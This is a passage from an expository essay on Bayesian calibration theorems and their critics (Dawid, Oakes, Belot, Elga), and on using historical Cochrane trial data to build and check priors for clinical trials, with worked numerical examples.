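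Kadane asked which finite run of results should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite run contradicts a claim about an infinite one. A finite version of the theorem shows that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 days. The chance of a gap of at least 20 points between the average forecast and the share of rainy days is then below 1%. A forecaster who saw such a gap would have strong grounds to doubt their probabilities, but the calculation doesn't show what the new ones should be.

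### Nature against the forecaster

Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that a coherent prior could adjust to its own errors well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. The one-page *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. In Oakes's example, nature sees each forecast and then sets the chance of rain. If the forecast is 50% or less, nature adds 50 points to it. If the forecast is higher, nature uses 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% to a 30% chance. In the long run, it therefore rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and nature can make any prior miscalibrated in this way. Nature can also do this without randomness, by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and at no other time.

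Dawid accepted the result in a published reply, "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference". But his *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) shows that if two sequences of forecasts both pass a demanding test of calibration on many subsets of days, they must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the values they agree on as objective probabilities, relative to the information the forecasters use. Someone who sees only past rainfall and someone who also has satellite images can give different probabilities of rain tomorrow, and both can be right in this sense.

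*Asymptotic Calibration*, by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, nature can choose outcomes that make the forecasts miscalibrated. But a forecaster who chooses among several forecasts at random can come as close to calibration as they like on any sequence of outcomes, even without knowing anything about what they are forecasting. A calibrated record alone is therefore poor evidence of expertise.

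### Is the certainty immodest?

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks that theorems like Dawid's count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride) begins with an easy case, in which someone who tosses a coin forever and starts with an open mind about its bias is practically certain to learn the bias. In the hard case that follows, someone sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence repeats a fixed pattern (is periodic).

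No finite number of digits can settle whether the record is periodic. Suppose that more digits could always move the observer's probability for "periodic" above or below one half. Someone who controls the record could then show a repeating pattern until the observer favours "periodic", break the pattern until the observer changes their mind, and keep alternating so that the observer never settles on an answer. Yet every Bayesian must give zero probability to being shown such a record, and Belot calls this required certainty a kind of arrogance.

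He makes the same complaint about calibration. In his example, someone forecasts snow, and he tests the days with forecasts of at least 50% separately from the days with lower ones. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated for uncountably many sequences of outcomes. Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens this result by showing that such failure is typical.

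The technical meaning of "typical" can be explained by a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of days to a weather record. One player, the spoiler, wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration. However good the record is so far, the spoiler can add a long stretch in which it snows only on days when the forecast was below 50%. The forecaster may recover during the other player's turns, but the spoiler always gets another turn. Because the spoiler can always win, mathematicians call the ruined records typical, regardless of how probable they are.

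Adam Elga (2015) responds in *Bayesian humility* by dropping countable additivity, a rule of probability that the theorems assume and that de Finetti refused to require. Bayesians who do the same can be as humble as they like about the long run, but they lose the protection against sampling to a foregone conclusion, which depends on the same rule. Gong et al. add that Bayesians with the modest opinions proposed by Elga, and by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, can become certain of a false hypothesis as evidence accumulates.

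*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Jessi Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Rafael Stern, argues that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it demands extreme opinions. In a topologically typical record of snow, for example, the share of snowy days keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Anyone who took typicality as a guide to belief would have to be certain that this will happen. Cisewski and her colleagues would instead call an opinion modest if new evidence can move it enough to resolve disagreements. *Pride and Probability* identifies classes of problems in which convergence to the truth is typical, and proves that all sufficiently complex classes also contain problems in which it isn't.

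Cisewski and her colleagues seem right that typicality is a bad guide to belief. But Dawid's complaint still holds, because it requires only that miscalibration is a real possibility. Elga's response doesn't remove the problem either, because the humility he allows concerns the infinite long run. The 1% limit on the probability of a 20-point gap over 1,000 days requires no infinite sequences, at least if the forecasts depend only on past outcomes. So a coherent forecaster who rejects countable additivity must still be nearly certain of doing well over those 1,000 days.

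### Calibrated and nearly useless

Even a calibrated forecaster may not be very useful. Dawid mentions one who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day. The table compares this forecaster with two others, assuming it rains on 30% of days. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
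|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Skilled | 90% on a quarter of days, 10% on the rest | Yes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the first group of days, 0% on the rest | No | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated because a tenth of the days with a forecast 100% chance of rain stay dry. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer these forecasts to a forecast of 30% every day. Statisticians call forecasts sharp if they concentrate probability on few possibilities. The usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

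The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they announce what they believe. If someone believes the probability is q and announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because someone who believed that rain had a 30% chance would expect the best result from announcing 0%.

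Like the constant forecast of 30%, a prior that describes all drugs may be perfectly calibrated across trials, but it ignores whatever people know about the drug being tested.

### Priors fitted to past trials

An analyst can estimate how effects vary instead of guessing. In 2021 the statisticians Erik van Zwet, Simon Schwab and Stephen Senn collected efficacy results from more than 20,000 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They analysed each trial's z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

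A z-statistic is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call the first part the signal-to-noise ratio. If no treatment did anything, the z-statistics would have a standard deviation of 1. The real ones varied more, and the model attributes the extra variation to real effects. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn described the signal-to-noise ratios with a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero:

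| Share of trials | Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.64 |

Designers who want 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level plan for a true effect 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. In the fitted distribution, the median size of this ratio is only about 0.8, so half of the trials had at most a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. Van Zwet and his colleagues expect an estimate that just reaches significance to exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

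An analyst can use the fitted distribution as a prior. The posterior mean is then 55% of the observed effect if z is 1, 63% if z is 1.96 and 80% if z is 4. This prior shrinks weak results more than strong ones, whereas a single normal prior centred on zero shrinks every result from a trial of a given size by the same proportion. In the running example, an average of 0.2 after 200 patients gives z = 2.83. If the trial were an ordinary trial from the Cochrane collection, the estimate would be 0.144 and the probability of benefit 0.986. The sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²) gave similar values, 0.133 and 0.990, and the wide prior gave 0.199 and 0.998.

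In 2024 van Zwet, Lu Tian and Robert Tibshirani tested this prior using the many Cochrane reviews that contain several trials of the same question, which together give a better estimate of the true effect than one trial does. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors and intervals with better coverage than the raw estimates, especially among statistically significant results. This is better evidence of calibration than a simulation that draws its effects from the analyst's own prior. But the prior and the test came from the same database, so the result provides little evidence about trials of a kind that Cochrane reviewers rarely see.

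It is also awkward that the prior describes effects in units of the standard error, which depends on the number of patients. In the running example, it gives θ a standard deviation of about 0.15 in a trial of 200 patients and 0.07 in a trial of 1,000. That makes some sense, because sponsors enrol more patients when they expect a smaller effect, so the planned size is a clue to the effect. But the formula also narrows the prior when a designer enlarges a trial only because more money has become available, and in that case the prior should not change.

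Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, also want priors that reflect historical effects. They report that drugs reaching phase 3 trials typically improve outcomes by 5 to 10 percentage points, and conclude that default priors are misinformative. For example, independent uniform priors on the response rates with and without a drug give the difference between them a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

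Jeffreys priors are even wider, giving the difference a standard deviation of 50 points. The density of this prior for the difference is highest at zero, so Sokolova and colleagues are mistaken in describing it as U-shaped, with most of its probability near ±100 points. Their conclusion still holds, because the prior gives a probability of about 37% to differences of more than 50 points, and almost no drug has an effect that large.

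They also describe experiments at the drug company Ciba-Geigy in the 1980s to find lethal doses. These used so few animals that a standard interval could cover every possible dose. Priors based on the boundaries between official toxicity classes gave usable answers.

### Which past trials count?

Anyone who fits a prior to past trials has to choose which trials to include, and Zhou and Ji see problems with both narrow and broad choices. A prior fitted only to earlier trials of pembrolizumab in solid tumours, for example, reflects an unusually successful drug. Using all trials regardless of drug and disease avoids that, but effects vary greatly over time, and different kinds of trial measure such different outcomes that one common distribution can hardly describe them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because a new trial belongs to many groups at once and each group has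 its own frequency.

Suppose that 30% of drugs in past trials worked. The rate was 60% in group A, which supplied a quarter of the trials, and 20% in group B, which supplied the rest. A new trial's data favour the drug by 20 to 1.

| Reference class | Prior probability that the drug works | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30% | 0.90 |
| Group A | 60% | 0.97 |
| Group B | 20% | 0.83 |

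With a threshold of 0.95, the drug passes only if the analyst uses group A. All three posteriors can be calibrated, because 90% of the drugs work among all trials with such data, an average of 97% in group A and 83% in group B.

Dawid had noticed the same problem in forecasting rain. A forecaster who has a uniform prior and treats the days as exchangeable eventually forecasts the long-run frequency, say 50%, and is calibrated overall. But if rain follows rain 80% of the time, the forecasts are far too low on days after rain. Choosing a reference class means choosing the subsets on which a prior has to be calibrated.

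Narrow groups contain few trials, though the narrowest seems the natural one to pick. Suppose ten past trials, each large enough to reveal its drug's true effect almost exactly, give effects around zero with an estimated standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.07 to 0.18, so the right weight for the prior could be anywhere from about 30 to about 200 patients.

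A hierarchical model compromises between a group's own rate and the overall rate, based on its estimate of how much groups differ. Suppose three of five drugs in a small group worked, compared with 30% overall, and the model gives the overall rate the weight of ten drugs. The estimate for the group is then (3 + 3)/(5 + 10), or 40%. Someone still has to judge which groups are exchangeable and so belong in the model.

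The choice of prior can also change the frequencies the prior is meant to describe. If a favourable prior drew companies with weaker candidates into an area, fewer of the new drugs would work and the prior would become too optimistic. Oakes's scenario, in which nature changes the frequencies in response to the forecast, is then less far-fetched than it sounds.

### Checking a prior against the data

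When the trial's results arrive, the analyst can compare them with what the prior predicted. Box's check, described earlier, does this. Little explains that Box based it on a way of splitting a model into two factors:

p(data, θ | model) = p(data | model) × p(θ | data, model)

Box used the second factor, the posterior, to estimate θ, and the first to criticise the model. The first is the distribution of the data before anyone saw them, averaged over the prior. If the observed data fall where this distribution has little probability, statisticians call this a prior-data conflict. The table gives the probability, after 200 patients, of an average at least as far from zero as the one observed.

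| Observed average | Sceptical prior, N(0, 0.1²) | Wide prior, N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 69% |

The check can reveal a prior that is too narrow or in the wrong place, but it is nearly useless for detecting one that is too wide, because no plausible result is surprising under a wide prior. It would therefore miss the mistake that raised the false discovery rate in Zhou and Ji's simulations.

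A single trial may not reveal a misplaced prior either. Suppose an analyst uses the enthusiastic prior N(0.2, 0.1²) for a drug that does nothing, and a check flags the prior when the trial average falls outside its central 95% predictive range. The check would flag the prior in only 29% of trials with 200 patients and 43% of trials with 1,000. The check is much stronger over a series of trials. If the analyst used this prior for 20 drugs whose real effects centred on zero, the average result would be about seven standard deviations below the prediction.

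A conflict between the prior and the data can have several causes. An average of 0.4 could mean that the sceptical prior was too narrow, but the drug may also be a rare exception to which the prior correctly gave a low probability. In a trial without a comparison group, the patients may simply have been recovering anyway.

If the analyst blames the prior and replaces it with the wide one, the posterior mean rises from 0.27 to 0.40. Critics object that this uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. In an extreme case, the analyst could centre a new prior on the observed 0.4 and give it the weight of 200 patients, which would make the posterior as narrow as if the trial had enrolled 400. Switching to a wider prior does not add false precision in this way, but it can still mislead if analysts switch only when the result disappoints them. A sponsor whose drug has just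 produced an average of 0.4 has an obvious reason to find fault with a sceptical prior.

The analyst can avoid using the data twice by putting the doubt into the prior beforehand. For example, the protocol could specify a mixture that gives 90% weight to N(0, 0.1²) and 10% to N(0, 1). If the average is 0.2, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the wide part to 5%, and the estimate is 0.137, almost the sceptic's answer. If the average is 0.4, the weight of the wide part rises to 72%, and the estimate is 0.36. The analyst moves away from the sceptical prior in response to the data, but by a rule that everyone could inspect in advance. Sokolova and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for borrowing from earlier trials.

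A mixture protects only against the mistakes someone thought to include. It would not help if the outcomes were far from normal, or if the clinic had recorded them wrongly. An analyst who finds such a problem afterwards has to change the model, which is incoherent but, according to Dawid, unavoidable. Readers can judge the change only if the analyst also publishes the posterior from the original prior.
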